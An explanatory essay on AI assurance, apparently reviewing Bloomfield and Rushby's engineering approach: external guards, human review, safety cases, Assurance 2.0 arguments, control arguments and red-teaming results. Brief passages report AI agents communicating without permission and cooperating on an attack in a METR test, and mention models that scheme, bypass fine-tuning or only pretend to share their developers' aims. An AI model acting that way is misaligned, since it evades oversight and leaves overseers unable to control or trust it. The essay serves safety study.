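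The machine-checked mathematical proofs of 2026 are a strong example. Lean is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a conventional program can check every step. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described an attempt by its AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved claim about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. Claude did not prove it, but improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy it. Claude and a staff member then wrote the proof of this result in Lean, and it passed a standard validation tool. Two mathematicians at Anthropic also examined the work.

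In *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026), a basic agent that alternated between a language model and Lean matched the successes of more elaborate agents on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it cost more on the hardest ones.

A formal proof may be many times longer than the human version. Mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). The extra length makes a proof harder to write but not harder to trust, because nobody has to read all of it.

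Somebody does have to read the statement of the theorem and confirm that it means what the mathematicians intended. If the formal statement mistakenly assumes a whole number that is both even and odd, any conclusion follows, so Lean will accept a valid proof that establishes nothing useful. This is the gap between verification and validation again. A mathematician can close it by reading the statement and the definitions behind it. But the specification of a large program may be too long for anyone to check with the same confidence, and nobody knows how to write a formal specification of good medical advice.

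### Human review

When no tool can check an output, developers often rely on people to do it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a patient probably can't verify an AI's explanation of its medical advice. Experts who know enough to check an output may not have time. In a military example from the report, an AI system identifies 100 potential targets a day, compared with 50 a year for human analysts. People still have to approve each target, but the volume makes meaningful oversight difficult.

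Wu and colleagues gave 101 doctors access to GPT-5.4 in a randomised study. The doctors did better with AI, but they often left out good recommendations the AI had made, and they scored lower than leading models alone. This is only indirect evidence about how well doctors review AI output, because the study did not measure how many AI errors they caught. Wu and colleagues also warn that people come to trust a generally accurate system, and that an incomplete answer then looks just like a complete one.

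### Why general rules make weak guards

A general-purpose model could write a love letter, a tax return or a computer virus. Its developers cannot list the hazards of every use, so Bloomfield and Rushby consider rules that might apply to all uses.

One candidate is a constitution, a list of written principles that Anthropic used to train Claude. A second AI compares Claude's responses with the principles, and its feedback shapes the training. One principle was to choose the response least intended to build a relationship with the user. That makes sense for a customer-service assistant, but could make Claude a poor partner for practising a foreign language. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the method to a fox guarding a henhouse, but concede that it seems rather effective. They would want an assured external guard to enforce the principles, which would have to detect which situation it was in.

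Anthropic replaced this constitution in January 2026. The new one explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. The explanations may help Claude adapt to circumstances that a short list does not cover. They also leave more to the model's judgement, and the dependability perspective places little or no reliance on that judgement.

Ethical rules have the same problem, and people also disagree about what the rules should be. Research on moral judgement suggests that people everywhere recognise care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, but societies weigh them differently. Suppose another vehicle runs a red light in front of a self-driving car, which can either crash into it or swerve onto a pavement full of people. Fairness may favour injuring the fewest people, while care may favour protecting the car's own passengers. Researchers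 have written programs that apply ethical principles to such invented dilemmas, but the programmer supplies the facts. A guard in a real car would have to get them from perception that nobody can assure.

For language models, the missing facts are often about the user. A request to rewrite an essay may come from somebody improving their English or from a student hiding plagiarism, and the text alone may not show which.

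To use reputation as a safeguard, developers would program the AI to value its public standing, much as eBay sellers and Uber drivers value their ratings. People would need a way to tell which AI had produced a given text or image, and some might conspire to reward harmful behaviour. To protect its reputation, the AI would also have to predict how people would judge a response before giving it, which again requires an accurate model of the context. Ratings can correct the AI only after people have seen what it did, which is too late if a single failure is unacceptable.

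Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise developers of general-purpose models to provide interfaces that let others add guards for particular applications. For example, Khanmigo, a teaching assistant that Khan Academy built on a language model, has mechanisms to detect plagiarism and other abuses. Its developers could add these because they knew its users would be students. In effect, they turned a general-purpose model into a system with a known function.

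### Safeguards inside and outside the model

Developers can also train a model to avoid harmful outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that this training will always be imperfect because language models contain huge numbers of defects, each of them rare.

Imagine two models that each fail once in a million demands. One has 100 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 10⁸ demands. The other has 100,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 10¹¹ demands. The chance that n demands reveal a fault with probability p is about 1 − e^(−np). For a billion demands, that is 99.995% for each fault in the first model and about 1% for each fault in the second. If the developers then repair every fault they have seen, without adding new ones, the results are very different:

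| | 100 faults at 10⁻⁸ | 100,000 faults at 10⁻¹¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate before repair | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Expected failures in a billion demands | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faults revealed | Nearly all 100 | About 1,000 (1%) |
| Failure rate after repair | About 5×10⁻¹¹ | About 9.9×10⁻⁷ |

The same effort makes the first model about 20,000 times more reliable and the second only 1% more reliable. An external check that caught 99% of bad outputs, whatever their cause, would reduce either model's failure rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸, even if nobody found the faults.

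The example assumes that developers repair faults one at a time, but teaching a model to refuse one dangerous request may also teach it to refuse thousands of similar ones. Training could therefore remove many rare faults at once, though it could also create new ones. Tracing the 1,000 failures to their causes would help show which of the two fault models is closer to reality. In the first, each fault causes about ten of the failures, while in the second, nearly every failure has a different cause.

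The 99% is also only an assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that checking a language model's output will often require more AI, which may share the first model's errors. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies gave safer medical advice than models that reviewed their own work, but the gains depended on a strong model as the final reviewer.

Internal and external safeguards can also work together. Better training reduces the number of bad outputs that reach the external check, just as the middle layer in a self-driving car reduces demands on the emergency brakes.

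### AFGI and slow social harm

Guards stop individual bad outputs, but AI can also do harm when every output is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby are most concerned about "Artificial Fairly General (or Fairly Good) Intelligence" (AFGI), their term for AI only a little more capable than that of 2025. Such AI can displace people without outperforming them if it is cheap and good enough.

One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is journalism, where well-researched reporting already struggles to compete with machine-written press releases and propaganda that look like news. As AI-written text fills the web, later models train on it and may get worse, an effect that researchers call model collapse. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a case in which xAI's model Grok refused a request on the grounds that it went against OpenAI's policy. They presume that Grok had learned this response from web text written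 by OpenAI's models.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe such harms as chronic, in contrast to an acute harm such as a crash. Unemployment may rise slowly over years, and people may gradually lose trust in institutions. As with climate change, the harm is hard to recognise and a response is hard to mobilise. A guard that inspects press releases one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

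Bloomfield and Rushby therefore put more weight on resilience. In their 2025 position paper, they call for research on safeguards inside and outside AI systems and on how society can adapt. They also warn that AI may become so embedded in social life that the real system is much larger than its designers thought. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are "normal" in systems whose parts interact in unplanned ways and where problems spread too quickly for anyone to intervene. Bloomfield and Rushby advise designers to avoid these conditions where possible.

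### The claims about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby became more confident that it was far off. In July 2024 they called its timing unknowable and conceded that it might arrive soon. By October they had concluded that current technology would not lead to AGI because language models are "model free", meaning that they match words by statistical association and have no model of the world. The June 2025 version says that true AGI is not in sight. It adds that AGI would be no great threat by itself until it had shared intentionality, the ability to form joint goals and pursue them as a team. Bloomfield and Rushby think humanity owes its power more to cooperation, society and culture than to intelligence.

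The strongest form of the "model free" claim, that language models have no world model at all, is no longer tenable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that it formed an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced that representation with the one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

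A weaker form of the claim fits the evidence better. In their October 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby accepted that implicit models might emerge in training but expected them to be unpredictable. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well but did not recover Newton's law of gravitation when they trained it further to predict forces. Wu and colleagues changed details of medical cases that should not have affected the advice, and every model they tested did worse.

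The mathematical results of 2026 undermine the argument that AGI must be remote because AI systems are "model free". Whatever internal models these systems have are good enough to produce new mathematics. The results are weaker evidence of how well AI performs when no tool can check its work.

Doubts about whether AI systems can cooperate as people do are now also less reassuring. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that AI agents had communicated without permission during a test and had worked together on an attack. It is debatable whether the agents shared intentions as people do, but they could act together either way. Developers can also run thousands of copies of one model, so an AGI might never be "by itself".

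Guards are still needed even if a language model has a world model, because nobody can show how accurate that world model is. An engineer cannot work out how often Claude will be wrong from the discovery of a representation of Texas inside it. Failures also become more serious as AI becomes more capable.

Cooperation among agents makes guards harder to design, because a guard on each agent might approve every message while the group did something nobody authorised. Bloomfield and Rushby would call this a system failure. Their concern about such failures has held up better than their view, in that October's position paper, that attention to existential risks is a distraction.

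## Safety cases and the governance of frontier AI

Several industries decide whether a system is safe enough to use based on a safety case, an assurance case about safety. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and since 2024 their use has spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Bloomfield and Rushby support this use, but they expect much more of a safety case than AI developers usually do.

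### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a strict form of assurance case made up of claims, evidence and an argument. Each claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings and must be either true or false. Evidence consists of observations, such as test results. The argument links claims and evidence in a tree, with the main claim at the top, subclaims beneath it and evidence at the bottom.

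Suppose a company wants to fly a drone over a test range without letting it cross the boundary. A guard brakes the drone when the navigation system places it 60 metres from the boundary. The drone flies at up to 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The guard takes half a second to react, and the reported position may be wrong by 5 metres. The case for this drone can use all five kinds of argument step that Assurance 2.0 allows:

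| Step | Purpose | Use in the drone's case |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Make a vague claim precise | "The drone stays in its airspace" becomes "the drone always stops before the boundary" |
| Decomposition | Split a claim into parts | The guard always brakes at 60 m, and the drone then needs less than 60 m to stop |
| Calculation | Work out one value from others | 5 m of position error + 10 m of reaction + 40 m of braking = 55 m |
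| Substitution | Replace a claim with one that is easier to show | "The position is accurate to 5 m" rests on "all test readings were accurate to 5 m" |
| Evidence incorporation | Connect a claim to evidence | Test logs show that all the readings were accurate to 5 m |

In many safety cases, the subclaims only make the claim above them likely. In Assurance 2.0, each step should be deductive, meaning that the subclaims guarantee the claim. A deductive step usually needs an extra "side-claim" stating the conditions under which it holds. The decomposition in the table needs the side-claim that only a late stop can carry the drone over the boundary. This side-claim is false if the motors can fail and the wind can blow the falling drone across, so the company also has to address motor failure.

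Reviewers record their doubts in the case as "defeaters". One reviewer might object that a tailwind of 5 metres per second could raise the drone's ground speed to 25. The drone would then cover 12.5 metres before the guard reacted and 62.5 metres while braking. With the position error, it would need 80 metres, 20 more than it has. This defeater is correct, so the main claim has no support until the company changes the drone or the case.

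The company could start braking at 90 metres and forbid flights in winds above 5 metres per second. A sudden gust might still exceed that limit. The company can accept this residual risk only after showing that it is negligible, perhaps because the fields beyond the boundary are empty. The defeater and its answer stay in the case so that later reviewers can find them.

Evidence counts according to how much it should change a reviewer's belief. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend compares the probability of seeing evidence E if claim C is true with the probability of seeing it if C is false:

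[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

Strong evidence scores close to 1 and worthless evidence close to 0. Suppose the company tested the navigation system in an open field, although the range has metal buildings that reflect satellite signals. An accurate system might pass this test with probability 0.95 and one that goes wrong near buildings with probability 0.90, so the score is only 0.03. In a test near the buildings, the faulty system's probability of passing might fall to 0.05, which would raise the score to 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to invented numbers. The main benefit of weighing evidence this way is that engineers have to ask whether they would have seen the same evidence if the claim were false.

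A finished case must be "indefeasible", meaning that the reviewers can think of no credible new information that would change the conclusion. Known doubts may remain if somebody has examined and accepted them.

Koopman objects that a safety case for a self-driving car cannot be deductive, because nobody can fully predict the open world the car drives in. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the steps can still be deductive if engineers explicitly record in the case what they do not fully understand, and then monitor it in operation or accept it as a residual risk. This is a good defence of the format, but it does not reduce the uncertainty. The case would need a side-claim that the engineers had found every important hazard, and nobody can show that for city traffic.

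Indefeasibility also depends on how well reviewers think of objections. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asked ChatGPT and Gemini to find defeaters in the claims of an engineering project. Both found many of the core risks. Both missed the defeater Bloomfield considered most important, though they identified its general class.

### A test on a frontier AI case

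*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an existing safety case template for cyberattacks. The main claim is that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It has two subclaims: the model would not make attackers better at conventional attacks, and it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Developers cannot test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the second subclaim relies on monitoring after release.

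Barrett and colleagues expanded one fragment of this argument, a hypothetical claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. They divided it into three subclaims about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting down the model, with a side-claim that these activities follow one another without delay.

The fragment needs seven probabilities. Three are for the evidence behind the subclaims, three for side-claims that the evidence is relevant, and one for the side-claim about delay. Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine them:

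- Product: multiply the seven probabilities, assuming that they are independent.
- Sum of doubts: subtract each probability from 1, add up the results, and subtract the total from 1. This gives a lower bound.

With illustrative values that included 60% for the evidence on detection, the product was about 20% and the sum of doubts gave a lower bound of zero. Reaching 95% by either method would require each of the seven probabilities to be about 99.3%. A full safety case is much larger, and if it had 70 such components, each at 99.3%, the product would be only about 60%.

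Barrett and colleagues also looked for a repeatable way to obtain the probabilities. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their panel was 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing roles such as economist and policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters.

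The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyberattack template. The panel put seven of them at 62% to 73%, including the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. It put the eighth, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, at only 19%. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which shows that the method is consistent but is weak evidence that the answers are right, because 50 copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes.

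Bloomfield and Rushby attach little meaning to the absolute totals, but use them to compare arguments and to decide which doubts to work on first. Many practitioners are more sceptical. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of numerical confidence and only one had a positive view.

Rushby's 95% confidence in aircraft software comes from the aviation industry's long record, which frontier AI lacks. Because of that record, nobody has to calculate the figure by multiplying the confidence in each part of a safety case.

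### How AI developers use safety cases

The template that Barrett and colleagues tested comes from a looser tradition, which began with a framework that Joshua Clymer and colleagues published in March 2024. It sorts safety arguments into four types:

- Inability: the model is not capable of causing the harm.
- Control: the model could cause the harm, but measures around it prevent this.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm, but there is reason to believe that it will not.
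- Deference: AI advisers that the developer has reason to trust judge the model to be safe.

Control arguments are the closest to Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability perspective. Inability arguments can be the strongest type in conventional engineering, where they can follow from a system's design. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. For a language model, developers instead infer inability from the model's failure to do something in tests, so the argument is only as good as the tests.

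In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York criticise this tradition from the standpoint of safety engineering. They object that most AI safety cases start when the model is finished and base the claim that it is safe on tests that found no serious problem. In their view, tests should be only one part of the argument, as in aviation, so a safety case should begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. It could then influence decisions such as whether to train a model in a way that makes its reasoning harder to read.

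They also find faults in how some cases are built. In the cyberattack template, evidence directly supports the claim about new kinds of attack, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. Barrett and colleagues expanded this claim, and supplying the missing argument revealed how much confidence it needed.

Other critics doubt safety cases are a good idea at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could stop testing once it had a single convincing case. Feakins and colleagues answer that building a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development, and that the British military keeps re-evaluating its systems until it decommissions them.

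This answers the objection in principle, but established industries also have a problem with "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. An AI company that wants to release a model has a motive to write such a case. Defeaters help only if the people who raise them are free to stop the release. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders to attack the case.

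Despite these doubts, safety cases have become part of frontier AI policy. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024 and has since published templates and sketches, including one for a control argument. Specialists in conventional assurance are also paying attention. Stroud (2026) included AI safety cases on the agenda of a talk, *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, that also covered nuclear systems. He works at Adelard, Bloomfield's firm, so the talk doesn't show that the report's ideas have spread far beyond its authors' circle.

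### The missing engineering steps

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their November 2024 paper for a conference on the safety frameworks of AI companies. They divided the classical engineering process into eight steps:

1. Environment
2. System requirements
3. Hazard analysis
4. Safety requirements
5. Validation of the requirements
6. Specification
7. Implementation and verification
8. Assurance case

Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for any trained network, and steps 1 to 5 are also difficult for general-purpose models. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore leave steps 1 to 5 to application developers, and suggest that model developers practise on a range of representative uses.

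They compared this process with "Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 proposal to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. The proposal combines a model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier, which correspond to steps 1, 4 and 7. In their view, it neglects hazard analysis, the validation of requirements and the assurance case, which are the steps that are hardest and most likely to fail.

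Aviation's record supports them, since its software failures trace back to step 5, not step 7. But the aviation industry knows how to do step 7, and nobody knows how to do it for neural networks. Research on verification therefore addresses a real gap, even if it leaves others open. That research is continuing, and Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar May 2026*, announced a talk by Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois on efficient formal verification of frontier models. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that such proofs are usually more like a search for particular kinds of fault than a demonstration that the whole network is correct.

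### Red-teaming and the scale of the risk

AI companies often look for dangerous behaviour by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "woefully incommensurate" with risks that the companies themselves describe as existential. In an evaluation they cite, OpenAI's o1 failed 26% of tests and DeepSeek's R1 failed all of them. Both models are now long out of date, but the example shows how far such results can be from the rates engineers require. Even weak assurance allows only one failure in 1,000, and o1's failure rate was 260 times that.

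The comparison is rough, because testers choose difficult prompts that ordinary users rarely send. If one request in 100,000 resembled the tests, a 26% failure rate would mean 2.6 failures per million requests, not far from modest assurance. The same score is much worse when the user is a determined attacker. If each attempt succeeds 26% of the time, independently of the others, ten attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. A test score is therefore a poor guide to failures in service unless one also knows who will use the model and how.

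Bloomfield and Rushby accept red-teaming as a first exploration but point out that assurance effort grows much faster than the risk. For the most critical aircraft systems, assurance typically costs more than development. If a model really could help somebody make a biological weapon, Bloomfield and Rushby would want far more effort on the model and measures outside it, such as controlling ingredients and developing antidotes.

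Bloomfield and Rushby also want finer grades of severe risk, each with its own level of monitoring and assurance. They would reserve "existential" for the end of humanity or of civilisation as we know it, and many kinds of catastrophe fall short of that. To make the analysis manageable, regulators could borrow the nuclear industry's "design basis", a set of worst credible events, such as the largest credible tsunami, that a plant must withstand. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that it may be hard to find a set that adequately covers the uses of AI.

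### Goals or codes of practice

The European Union's 2024 AI law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Bloomfield and Rushby expect more benefit from these rules than from most government measures on AI, but they would prefer goal-based regulation, in which the regulator states what a developer must achieve and the developer uses an assurance case to show that it has done so. Other industries moved toward goal-based regulation because they learned that assurance must address the hazards of a specific system in a specific environment.

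Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this argument is strongest for systems with a known function. For a general-purpose model, a code that requires certain tests and reports may be more practical. Goal-based regulation also needs people who can judge a long technical argument. The US aviation regulator relies partly on engineers employed by the manufacturers, since few others know the products well enough. Bloomfield and Rushby think this has mostly worked well, but they concede that the 737 MAX showed how a company can capture its own overseers.

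### Safe AI or safe use of AI

In their October 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby sum up their policy as "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". They consider the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and make four requests of policymakers:

- Regulate the deployed system and its setting, not just the model, and encourage assurance cases for whole systems.
- Give priority to tools and evidence that help the organisations responsible for a risk to understand it.
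- Encourage or require external monitoring, diversity, separation of components and fail-safe mechanisms, especially in high-risk uses.
- Put near-term harms from capable general-purpose AI ahead of speculative existential risks.

The first three requests follow from the report's engineering argument, but work on the model is still necessary because many guards use AI themselves and some hazards arise before anybody builds an application around the model. The third request also does little about people who run a downloadable model on their own computers, because they can leave out the guards. In those cases, any safety has to come from the model or from society's other defences.

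The fourth request is the weakest. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the focus on existential risk as a distraction that amounts to regulatory capture, since it leaves companies free to cause other harms. But they also write that an existential threat would require massive assurance even if its probability were low, and they write in their 2025 report that the timing of AGI is unknowable. Together, these are reasons to start early, because methods for that much assurance would take many years to develop. If current methods are too weak for the risk, that is a reason to improve them.

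Feakins and colleagues show that safety engineers can work on the risks of frontier AI without giving up their own standards. They apply conventional risk assessment to two hazards: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
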